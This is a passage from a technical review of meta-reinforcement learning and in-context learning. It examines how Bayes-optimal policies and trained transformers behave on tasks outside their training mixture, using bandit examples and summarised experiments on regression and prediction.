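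These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies to a policy trained to a high standard on the mixture in question. General language models haven't been trained that way on slot machines, and nobody knows what prior their training corresponds to. The studies are evidence against the looser assumption that a model with enough general training will explore well wherever exploration is useful.

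*When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models trained on slot machines, either by imitating a good algorithm such as UCB or by reinforcement learning. The models improved, mostly through more sophisticated exploitation. Those rewarded for imitating UCB often did better than UCB itself, partly because they could drop an option for good after a few bad results. The paper treats this as stopping too early, but it may not be a mistake, because UCB is not Bayes-optimal and, with a limited number of pulls, the Bayes-optimal policy also abandons some options after little evidence. To determine whether these models explore too little, they would have to be compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for the same mixture and horizon.

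Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of meta-reinforcement learning on a language-model agent in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on text versions of several tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Minesweeper, and Webshop, a simulated online shop. During training, the agent had up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, it wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, which stayed in its history for the next attempt. The training algorithm credited early attempts with part of the reward from later ones, and each reflection with the reward of the attempt that followed. For comparison, they trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, using the same number of attempts per update.

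The percentages of problems solved, with the strongest of the ordinary methods in the comparison, were as follows:

| Task | Training | 1 attempt | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
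| Webshop | Single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the agent trained across attempts did worse than the conventionally trained agent on the first attempt but much better by the third. The theory predicts this pattern when the objective covers several attempts. In Sokoban the player can see everything, so there is less to find out, and the two agents' first-attempt scores were about equal. The agent trained across attempts also varied its moves more. But variety alone is not useful exploration, since the untrained model varied its moves the most and solved few problems.

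Jiang and colleagues did not compare their agent with a Bayes-optimal one, but two of their results suggest that it fell short of optimal. It solved 80.5 per cent of Minesweeper games within three attempts when given only its written reflections, but 74.4 per cent when also given the record of its earlier moves. Extra information cannot make an optimal policy worse, because the policy can ignore it. In Sokoban and Webshop, the success rate over three attempts was highest when training discounted later attempts moderately. A fully optimised policy should score best on that measure when later successes count almost as much as early ones, so heavier discounting probably helped by making the training problem easier.

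Training took roughly twice as long with this method because attempts at the same problem have to run one after another. The model has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about how well today's strongest agents explore.

### Adaptation that nobody designed

Premises 1 and 2 describe a set-up that developers choose, in which separate tasks are drawn at random and memory is reset between them. Ortega and colleagues argue that training a network on one endless stream of data can create nearly the same conditions.

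Suppose a network predicts coin flips from a dispenser that occasionally changes its coin. The network's memory has a finite number of states, so if the stream is long enough, at least one state must recur repeatedly. If we cut the stream each time that state recurs, every piece begins with the same memory, like an episode after a reset, but the coin may be different, as if a training program had drawn a new task. A learning algorithm that adjusts the weights on a long stretch of the stream then averages over many such pieces. The network isn't told which coin is in use, so it predicts best by inferring the coin from recent flips. Training therefore favours a network that learns by updating its memory, even though the developers set only one prediction problem.

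The argument shows that the conditions for this kind of learning can arise unplanned, but not how well a given network will exploit them, which again depends on premises 3 and 4. The mixture here consists of whatever hidden conditions the source is in when the memory state recurs, rather than ones a developer has chosen or listed. Ortega and colleagues warn that developers cannot easily control what a network learns to adapt to in this way, and that it could acquire undesirable properties as a result.

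## What Bayes-optimality says about situations outside the training mixture

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal for one prior, so its behaviour in a new situation depends on how that situation relates to the prior. There are four possibilities, and the game from the earlier sections can illustrate them all. Machine A gives 0.6 points on every pull, machine B is equally likely to give 1 point every time or nothing every time, and the player has ten pulls.

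| Situation | Example | Posterior | What the theory determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same mixture | Another game with one of the two usual B machines | Correct on average | The highest possible average return |
| Task of low probability | An unusual B machine that appears in 1 game in 100 | Defined, but gives the actual task little weight at first | The best policy for the mixture, which may do badly in this task |
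| Task of zero probability, familiar history | B pays nothing, as a worthless machine would, but would pay later | Defined, but rules out the actual task | The best response to the familiar tasks |
| History that no training task could produce | B pays 1 point, then nothing | Undefined | Nothing |

### New draws and rare tasks

The guarantee applies fully to new environments drawn from the same mixture, because the average return over many of them is J(θ), the quantity training maximised.

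A system that only predicts incurs little extra loss when the true task has a low prior probability. For the −log p loss used to train predictors, Ortega and colleagues show that a Bayesian predictor's total loss over a sequence exceeds that of a predictor that knows the task M by at most −log p(M). This bound is about 6.9 for a task with a prior probability of one in a thousand. It doesn't depend on the sequence's length, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

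A predictor receives the evidence whatever it forecasts. A policy that acts may stop collecting evidence before the rare task has revealed itself, as a third kind of B shows. This "late" machine pays nothing on its first pull and 1 point on every later pull. Suppose the mixture contains it with probability e and divides the remaining probability equally between the good and the worthless machine. The player pulls B once and gets nothing. This rules out the good machine, and the posterior probability of the late machine is

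q = e / (e + (1 − e)/2) = 2e / (1 + e)

With nine pulls left, going back to A brings an average of 5.4 points. Pulling B again brings 9 points if the machine is late. If it is worthless, that pull earns nothing and the remaining eight pulls, spent on A, bring an average of 8 · 0.6 = 4.8. If q is the probability that B is late, trying it again averages 4.8 + 4.2q points. This is better than going back to A only if q exceeds 1/7, which requires e to exceed 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent.

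If the late machine makes up 5 per cent of the mixture, the Bayes-optimal policy abandons B after one disappointing pull and earns 5.4 points from A when 9 were available. It behaves as it would if the mixture contained no late machines. A task can therefore be in the support of the mixture without influencing what the policy does.

A longer game lowers the threshold. With n pulls left after the first zero, the second try is worthwhile if e exceeds 3/(4n + 3), which is 1/133 in a game of 100 pulls and about 1/1,333 in a game of 1,000. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) describe the general pattern in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. Over a very long horizon, any positive prior probability for the actual task (a "grain of truth") is sufficient, because Bayesian algorithms should eventually converge to the optimal policy. This is little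 help over a short horizon, and their example is a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves.

Discounting can keep the threshold high even in an endless game. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second try is worthwhile only if e exceeds about 7 per cent.

### A missing task that resembles a familiar one

If the training mixture contained no late machines and the policy meets one after deployment, its prior is misspecified, meaning it gives the actual task zero probability. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior, because a worthless machine would also have paid nothing on the first pull. The posterior probability that B is worthless rises to 1, and the policy switches to A for the rest of the game.

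Later evidence could not correct this posterior in favour of the late machine, since Bayes' rule multiplies its prior probability, which is zero. In this game no such evidence even arrives. Every pull of A brings the expected 0.6 points, so nothing in the history conflicts with the mistaken conclusion. (Universal priors, which give some probability to every computable task, would not leave the late machine out, but its weight might still fall below the threshold.)

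When contrary evidence keeps arriving, the posterior usually settles on the closest available task, meaning the one that gives the observations the highest probability on average. In the version of the game where B pays out with probability 3/4 in one task and 1/4 in the other, suppose the real machine pays out with probability 0.55. Each payout multiplies the odds in favour of the 3/4 machine by three, and each failure divides them by three. After 100 pulls with 55 payouts, the odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

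The policy would then keep pulling B, expecting 0.75 points per pull. It would actually average 0.55, less than the 0.6 it could get from A, and further pulls would tend to strengthen the error. The 3/4 machine predicts the payouts better than the 1/4 machine does, but it leads to the wrong choice. The best action in the real game is to pull A, as it would be with the 1/4 machine.

Sometimes the posterior does not settle. If the real machine paid out exactly half the time, neither available task would be closer to it. While the player kept pulling B, the odds would keep drifting up and down, and could strongly favour each task at different times. Ortega and colleagues note that even when the prior includes the true task, the posterior need not converge, although the predictions do. For example, two tasks that lead to the same observations keep their relative probabilities forever.

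### How much a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz and colleagues measure how wrong a prior is by its total variation distance from the true one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of tasks, and we can write it as ε. Leaving out a late machine that makes up a share e of the games produces a distance of e. They prove that Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses, compared with Thompson sampling with the right one, at most

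2 · H² · ε · B

where H is the number of steps and B is the largest difference in average reward between two actions in the same task.

The bound grows with the square of H because of two effects. The wrong prior can change the choice at every step, so the probability that it changes the course of the episode can grow in proportion to H. Once that happens, the reward at stake can also grow in proportion to H. Simchowitz and colleagues construct games with many machines in which the loss grows this fast, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. They also extend the bound to environments with hidden and changing states.

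The theorem covers algorithms whose choices shift gradually as the posterior shifts. An exactly Bayes-optimal policy can switch abruptly, as it does when e passes 1/13, but its loss is also bounded. Let B now be the range of possible rewards at each step. Replacing one prior with another at distance ε changes the average return of any fixed policy by at most ε · H · B. Under the wrong prior, the policy that is optimal for that prior does at least as well as the policy that is optimal for the true prior. Switching to the true prior changes each policy's return by at most ε · H · B, so the first policy can trail the second by at most 2 · ε · H · B.

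For ten pulls and e = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 points, compared with 2 points for Thompson sampling. The Bayes-optimal policy actually loses nothing, because a late machine that rare would not change the policy's behaviour even if the prior included it.

These limits are reassuring when the deployment mixture is nearly the same as the training mixture. However, they apply only to the average loss, which can be small even when the loss on the missing task is large. If deployment consists entirely of situations absent from training, ε is 1 and both limits exceed the total reward at stake.

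A prior can also be accurate about each option separately and still lead to poor choices. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated games of ten pulls on six machines whose average payouts were correlated, so a result from one machine carried information about others. A Thompson sampler that had learned only the typical payout of each machine levelled off at much lower performance than one that had also learned the correlations. The latter performed almost as well as a sampler that started with the correct prior.

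### Histories that no training task could produce

Suppose B pays 1 point on the first pull and nothing on the second. Neither of the two original machines does this, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the posterior to be any distribution in such a case and suggest the prior as a default. Ortega and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring each task to specify probabilities for the next observation after every possible past. These conventions keep the formulas meaningful, but we cannot predict from them how a trained network will respond.

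The training objective does not settle the question either, because a history that never occurs in training adds nothing to J(θ). Suppose two networks both test B first. One treats B as good after the first payout and pulls it for the rest of the game. The other switches to A whenever the latest pull of B paid nothing. Both average 7.7 points in training, the highest possible score. If B stops paying for good after one payout, the first network ends with 1 point and the second with 5.8. If B skips only one payment, the first gets 9 points and the second again gets 5.8.

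Which of the two emerges from training depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favor some solutions among those that fit the training data. The example also illustrates Ortega and colleagues' remark about combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training. The network has encountered the memory state "B is good" and pulls of B that give no reward, but it has never had to respond to the two together.

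Bayes-optimality on the training mixture also doesn't determine what a policy pursues in situations outside it. One network might investigate what an unfamiliar situation rewards, while another repeats a habit from a task that looks similar, and both could have a perfect training score. The optimality theorem therefore neither establishes nor rules out that a broadly trained policy will pursue whatever a new situation rewards.

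In practice, a very rare history differs little from an impossible one. Suppose that on each pull B malfunctions with a small probability δ and pays the opposite of its usual amount. A payout followed by a zero is then equally likely with either machine, so the posterior returns to 1/2, and with eight pulls left the best response is to try B again. This is true whether δ is one in a hundred or one in a million, but the history appears in only about a fraction δ of training episodes. When δ is one in a million, the wrong response would lower the average return by little more than a millionth of a point, so training would provide almost no signal to correct it.

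Coverage is therefore a more useful notion than support. It is the degree to which the training mixture gives probability to a situation and to others like it. Ortega and colleagues similarly assume that a trained predictor matches the Bayesian answer only for the most probable sequences.

### How a finite list of levels hides part of the problem

Even in ordinary use, a deployed policy can encounter histories that were impossible in training. If developers train an image-based policy on a fixed list of levels, the first image of a new level may already be one that no level on the list could have produced. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) examines what the best policy would be in this situation.

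They illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. With enough training on a limited number of zoos, the robot learns to read all their maps perfectly, so relying on the map earns the most reward in those zoos. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads new maps correctly less than 95 per cent of the time, looking through the windows is the better strategy there, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

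The map contains all the necessary information, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But the robot does not know how to read new maps, and the effect is the same as if the otters' location were partly hidden.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a guessing game that uses small pictures of clothing. The player sees one picture and guesses its category until correct, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained a network by a standard method on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either answered correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two variants matched it on the training pictures and did better on new ones. The first guessed at random after its first mistake, and the second worked through the categories from most to least likely.

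Suppose that the three plausible categories for a new picture have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Guessing them in order of probability loses 0.2 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.4 points on average. Repeating the first guess loses 0.3 · 20 = 6 points on average if the episode stops after 20 guesses. The two strategies score the same in training, because a network that classifies every training picture correctly on its first guess never makes a second.

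Ghosh and colleagues formalise the idea as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. They start with a prior over what the full environment might be like and update it on the training levels. Each test episode then takes place in an environment drawn from the posterior, and the agent does not know which one. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP.

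The policy that generalises best is therefore Bayes-optimal for the uncertainty that remains after seeing the training levels. Ordinary training optimises for the training levels themselves, where each image identifies its level, so no uncertainty remains. In the guessing game, the two objectives favour the same first answer but different behaviour after a mistake.

The difference can be arbitrarily large. One of the paper's proofs uses an action that earns 1 point per step in nearly all of the candidate environments and loses a large amount in the rest. If the action earns 1 point in 99 per cent of the environments and loses 199 in the others, always taking it averages −1 point per step. Choosing at random between it and an alternative that scores 0 averages −0.5. Always taking the action is therefore worse on average than choosing at random, even though it is optimal in 99 per cent of the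 environments.

The right amount of randomness in a policy depends on how uncertain the agent should be at each point, so making the policy more random everywhere is not a general solution. For example, a good maze-solver without memory might move predictably in mazes like those from training and more randomly in unfamiliar ones.

Ghosh and colleagues propose LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP) as a practical remedy. It trains several policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels, and penalises each for departing from the combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action to which at least one member assigns high probability. Ghosh and colleagues compared an ensemble of four policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in four video games with 200 training levels each. LEEP scored higher on new levels in three games and about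 the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's performance on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline.

An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in the maze game, but by less than LEEP did. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude approximation to the posterior. The results support their claim that ordinary training discards useful uncertainty, but they don't show how close LEEP comes to the best possible policy.

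### Unfamiliar situations treated as known risks

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) raises a different concern, that a Bayes-optimal agent treats risk and ambiguity the same way because it reduces each to an expected reward. Risk means the outcome is uncertain but its probabilities are known, as with a roulette wheel, while ambiguity means the probabilities themselves are unknown. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight. The concern would remain even if developers could supply a prior for every situation.

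Their example is a choice between two boxes of marbles. The left box has a known average payoff of zero. The right box contains ten blue marbles, but the player doesn't know what a blue marble is worth. A Bayesian who considers −1, 0 and +1 equally likely also expects an average payoff of zero from the right box, and so is indifferent. An ambiguity-averse player considers several priors, values each box by the least favourable one, and takes the left box. As the player learns what blue marbles pay, the priors come to agree and the two ways of choosing converge.

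Whether ambiguity aversion is rational is disputed. Critics see it as a failure to form a proper prior, and defenders reply that acting confidently on an invented prior is not sensible either. Ambiguity aversion differs from ordinary pessimism. Someone who avoids an urn of unknown composition because they suspect it contains few winning marbles should prefer it once the winning and losing colours are swapped. In the thought experiments of Daniel Ellsberg that Grau-Moya and colleagues discuss, people avoid the urn both before and after the swap, which no single prior can explain.

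Their remedy detects unfamiliar situations by using the fact that training does not determine how a network behaves in them. They train an ensemble of networks on familiar tasks from different random starting weights. The networks approach the same solution where they have training data but tend to disagree elsewhere. A top-level policy then learns to act on the ensemble's estimates of each action's value. Its training includes some tasks that are new to the ensemble, so it learns how to act when the estimates conflict.

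In one experiment, an ensemble of 20 networks was trained on white, green and red marbles, while the top-level policy also encountered blue ones. The policy received only the average and spread of the ensemble's estimates, not the colours. The system then chose between an urn of worthless white marbles and one containing yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the policy had seen before. The more yellow marbles there were, the more the networks' estimates differed. As their number increased, the system avoided the urn with yellow marbles more often if blue marbles had carried a penalty in training, and chose it more often if they had carried a reward.

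The result was similar in a grid where the agent walked around collecting marbles, including grey ones that were new to it. Agents with good experiences of blue marbles collected more of the grey ones, while those with bad experiences collected fewer and also missed slightly more of the green marbles, which they had learned were valuable.

The method trains the top-level policy on unfamiliar inputs, so the policy learns a prior about what unfamiliar things are worth. Its caution is justified only if later surprises resemble the ones in training. The method also works only if the ensemble disagrees. A late machine that pays nothing on its first pull produces the same history as a worthless one, so a well-trained ensemble would agree on going back to A, and the top-level policy would have no sign that anything was unfamiliar.

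## How trained predictors behave on tasks they never saw

When a network receives a history that never or almost never occurred in training, its response depends on its inductive bias. Researchers can observe this bias directly in prediction experiments. A predictor takes no actions and receives no rewards, so it cannot influence the evidence it gets. For simple families of tasks, researchers can also calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction under any prior they choose, then check which prior fits the network's output. Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers call the behaviour in-context learning because the network infers the task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

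### Memorising and generalising predictors

Suppose a training program creates two coins by drawing each coin's probability of heads at random between 0 and 1, and happens to get 3/4 and 1/4. Every training sequence then comes from one of these two coins. The memorising predictor takes the tasks seen in training as its prior, which here means 1/2 for each coin. The generalising predictor takes as its prior the wider family from which the program drew the tasks. Here that is every probability between 0 and 1, so it uses the formula (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). The two predictors give these probabilities for heads on the next flip:

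| Flips so far | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 15 heads, 5 tails | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 55 heads, 45 tails | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The memorising predictor is exactly optimal for the training mixture, and it does better on average on the two training coins because it has less to infer. Its predictions can be very inaccurate on a new coin. In the last row, it treats a nearly fair coin as the 3/4 coin, the same error that a misspecified prior caused with machine B.

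Both predictors average the forecasts for individual tasks, weighted by the posterior. They differ only in which tasks they average over:

memorising: Σ p(wᵢ | h) · f(wᵢ), summed over the K tasks seen in training

generalising: ∫ p(w | h) · f(w) dw, taken over the whole family

Here w is a task, h is the sequence of examples so far, and f(w) is the best forecast when the task is known to be w.

### Regression with a limited number of tasks

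The comparison between these two predictors goes back to Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In their experiments a task is a list w of eight numbers, and each example pairs eight random inputs x with one output:

y = w·x + noise

The product w·x multiplies each input by the corresponding number in w and adds up the results. The noise has variance 0.25. The transformer receives up to 16 examples of the same task and predicts each output from the examples before it. Before training, the program draws K lists w from a normal distribution, each defining one task, and it reuses these K tasks throughout training with fresh inputs and noise. The test uses new lists from the same distribution.

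Both ideal predictors estimate w and then compute w·x. The memorising predictor's estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks,

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²)

where Sᵢ is the sum of squared errors that task i would have made on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor's estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs, one example per row, y contains the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. With only one input per example, it reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), the ordinary least-squares slope pulled slightly towards zero. The training tasks do not appear in the formula at all.

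With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the memorising predictor. The transformer was near-optimal on its training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression, doing much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues next increased the number of training sequences per task. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training favoured memorising, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. The transformer already had some ability on new tasks well below the threshold.

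Even with thousands of training tasks, the two ideal predictors still differed at the threshold, where the memorising one did clearly worse on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer had memorised the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each remembered task with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this blurred version of the memorising predictor. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal one, a transformer trained on enough tasks matched the optimal predictor for that distribution, so it hadn't simply defaulted to ridge regression.

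The number of tasks needed roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ for 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The test tasks in this experiment were new only in that they were not among the K training tasks. Both sets came from the same normal distribution, so the training tasks were a random sample of the whole family, with no kind of task missing.

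### Leaving out a whole region of tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, deliberately left a region of tasks out of training. Their tasks are also linear, with ten numbers in w, but every w has length 1, so the tasks form the surface of a sphere. Training tasks come only from a cap, the points within an angle φ of a chosen centre, which covers the whole sphere at φ = 180°. The researchers trained 12 transformers, increasing φ by 15° from one to the next, and tested each on narrow bands of tasks at different distances from the centre.

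Below about 120°, the transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above that, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the side of the sphere opposite the centre. The transition moved to about 135° when Goddard and colleagues added noise with variance 0.25 to the outputs.

The exact Bayesian estimator for the cap does not generalize this far, because it gives no weight to directions outside the cap. Goddard and colleagues note that at best it picks the nearest direction inside. For the task directly opposite the centre of a 120° cap, the nearest training task is 60° away, and predicting with it gives a mean squared error of 1, no better than always predicting zero.

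The transition was also near 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere. The ten-dimensional result looks less impressive on its own, because there the cap covers about 94 per cent. Changing the depth of the network from two to ten layers did not move the transition.

The number of training tasks and their spread had separate effects on generalization. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps of different sizes on a sphere. With few tasks, the networks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they handled new tasks inside it but not outside. They did well on the whole sphere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap.

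Goddard and colleagues found comparable transitions in a classification problem and in regression with small nonlinear functions. They also list changes that made transformers fail in other studies, such as inputs from an unfamiliar distribution, a different kind of relation between inputs and outputs, and tasks orthogonal to all the training tasks. They suggest that more varied training inputs might fix the first of these failures. Extending a rule to the rest of the sphere is easier than handling most changes a deployed system could meet, because the same formula, least squares, works everywhere on the sphere.

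Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers beat the Bayesian estimator outside the cap because they failed to fit the Bayesian optimum, but this is too strong for the noiseless version. Ten noiseless examples determine w completely, so if w lies outside the cap, no training task could have produced the history and the posterior is undefined. A network could be perfect on the training mixture and still apply least squares to such a history. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) similarly argues that the training distribution does not determine what a language model does with instructions it never saw paired with the intended task.

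With noise, every history has some probability under the cap prior, so the optimum is defined for every history. But if the true task lies opposite the centre of a 135° cap, 50 noisy examples from it are typically more than 10²⁰ times less likely under the nearest training task than under the true one. Such histories practically never occur in training, so departing from the optimum on them does not measurably raise the training loss. The regression experiment of Raventós and colleagues is better evidence of a real shortfall, because its transformers lost accuracy on the training tasks themselves.

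### Loss against complexity

If memorising gives a better training score, why does a network ever learn to generalise? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss (the average prediction error in training) and complexity. They trained transformers on three families of tasks, which were drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. In all three, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, the generalising predictor or a blend of the two:

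output = q · memorising + (1 − q) · generalising

The weight q depends on the amount of training n:

log(q / (1 − q)) = γ · n¹⁻ᵅ · ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is how much more complex the memorising predictor is, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fit the constants γ and α, and an exponent inside ΔC, to the network's behaviour.

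Early in training the complexity term dominates, q is close to 0 and the network generalises. The loss term grows with training and can eventually outweigh it. The two predictors have equal weight at

n* = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Training on more tasks raises ΔC, because the memorising predictor has to store all of them, and lowers ΔL, because the stored tasks cover more of the family. Both changes delay the crossover. For example, if α were 1/2, doubling ΔC alone would quadruple n*.

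The formula accounts for three patterns. With few tasks, memorising takes over almost immediately. With very many, training ends before memorising takes over. With an intermediate number, the network first learns to handle new tasks, then loses the ability later in training. Raventós and colleagues had already seen this last pattern in a smaller transformer, whose predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The time at which they turned away grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks.

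The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs across 72 combinations of task family, network width and other settings. For regression, it explained 97 per cent of the variation on average. It is also consistent with the finding that wider networks memorised more. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small transformer raised the number of tasks it needed to generalise, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered that number.

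The complexity estimate is the weakest part of the account. In three of the classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit. They tested the formula on sequences from the training tasks but have not yet extended it to new tasks.

The size of ΔL depends on sequence length. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The best memorising predictor came close to its final accuracy after about 100 symbols, while the corresponding generalising predictor needed about 10,000 to reach comparable accuracy. Knowing the training tasks therefore helps most when the predictor has seen few symbols.

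### Why generalising comes first

Several studies from 2026 derive the same order of events from simpler models. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) models documents drawn from a set of topics. A specialised predictor has to learn the word frequencies of every topic, while the in-context predictor needs only one map from the words seen so far to the next word, and the size of that map does not depend on the number of topics. Above a certain number of topics, the in-context solution therefore appears first. It lasts longer when there are more topics, but the specialised solution eventually replaces it.

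Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, obtain the result without a neural network. They train kernel regression, a classical method that combines features fixed in advance, on 16 regression tasks with five inputs each. As the amount of training data grows, the method first learns the average of the training tasks, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the memorising predictor.

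The method learns products of a few quantities before products of many. A rough version of ridge regression needs products of only three quantities (a past input, its output and the new input). Telling 16 stored tasks apart needs products of many more, so the method learns to do it later. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalising solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one.

They also tested the idea on transformers. They adjusted the training tasks to remove their finer statistical irregularities, which substantially delayed memorising even though the number of tasks stayed the same. They think the number of tasks matters less than how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution. This is compatible with the threshold in the earlier experiments, because a large random sample has fewer irregularities than a small one.

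Researchers disagree about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformer for 2 million steps, four times the usual length, and above the threshold it kept approaching ridge regression. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar split, in which longer training raised the error on new tasks when there were few training tasks and steadily lowered it when there were many.

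Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a network can approach both predictors at once. Suppose the two ideal predictors are 1 unit apart and the network moves from 0.20 to 0.18 units from the generalising one, ridge regression, and from 0.90 to 0.85 from the memorising one. It is now closer to both, but its distance from the memorising predictor has fallen by more, so it has shifted towards memorising in relative terms. They observed such shifts with 256 and 512 tasks and think all their networks would probably memorise eventually. They did not train long enough to find out, and some of their networks levelled off before reaching the memorising predictor. In their own formula, n* also grows without limit as ΔL approaches zero.

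### Which new tasks a prompt can elicit

Users usually give a deployed language model a new task through its prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) examines when a prompt can make a trained predictor near-optimal for a chosen target. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, a prompt is additional history and can only change the posterior over tasks. If the target is a single task in the support of the training mixture, a long enough prompt concentrates the posterior on it.

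One of the two kinds of target that can be out of reach is a task that requires different behaviour from every task in the training mixture. A coin with an unfamiliar bias would not count if training covered all biases. Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what counts for a large language model, since nobody knows its training mixture explicitly.

The other is a target that is itself a mixture, even if each part is familiar. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every bias, then looked for prompts that would prepare them for a coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The ideal forecast for this coin after one head is 0.68. A prompt of three heads and three tails leads an ideal predictor trained on all biases to expect a nearly fair coin, so its forecast after one further head is only 5/9, or about 0.56. No sequence of flips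 can make a predictor with this prior uncertain between two biased coins, as the target requires.

The experiments confirmed this. No prompt made the networks optimal for the two-coin target, but adjusting the weights did. For a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads, Genewein and colleagues found a prompt that worked, but it was a soft prompt, a series of numerical vectors that don't correspond to actual flips. The best prompt of six real flips fell short. Soft prompts even made an untrained transformer predict fairly well. The Bayesian account doesn't cover this result, because soft prompts never occur in training.

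Tong and colleagues describe a way for an agent to perform tasks that had zero probability in training. For example, an agent may never have seen a complete office procedure but may know how to extract a field, convert a record and check a result. If it follows a plan made of such steps, it has to recognise only one familiar subtask at a time. Errors accumulate across steps, so one poorly learned step can spoil the outcome. Tong and colleagues assume the plan is given and do not address how an agent would find it.

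### Short of the optimum, or Bayesian under another prior

The regression results are in tension with the argument from Bayes-optimality. The exact optimum for the training tasks is the memorising predictor, which does poorly on new tasks. The transformers that handled new tasks did so because they fell short of that optimum. At intermediate task diversity, further training improved their score but removed this ability. Training that brings a network closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour therefore does not necessarily make it better at unfamiliar tasks.

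Wurgaft and colleagues object to calling the successful networks non-Bayesian. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal if the prior is the normal distribution that produced the tasks. Learning ridge regression can also be rational for a learner that starts out preferring simple predictors and gives up that preference only as evidence accumulates. On this view, the network is approximately Bayesian, but its prior is broader and simpler than the list of training tasks.

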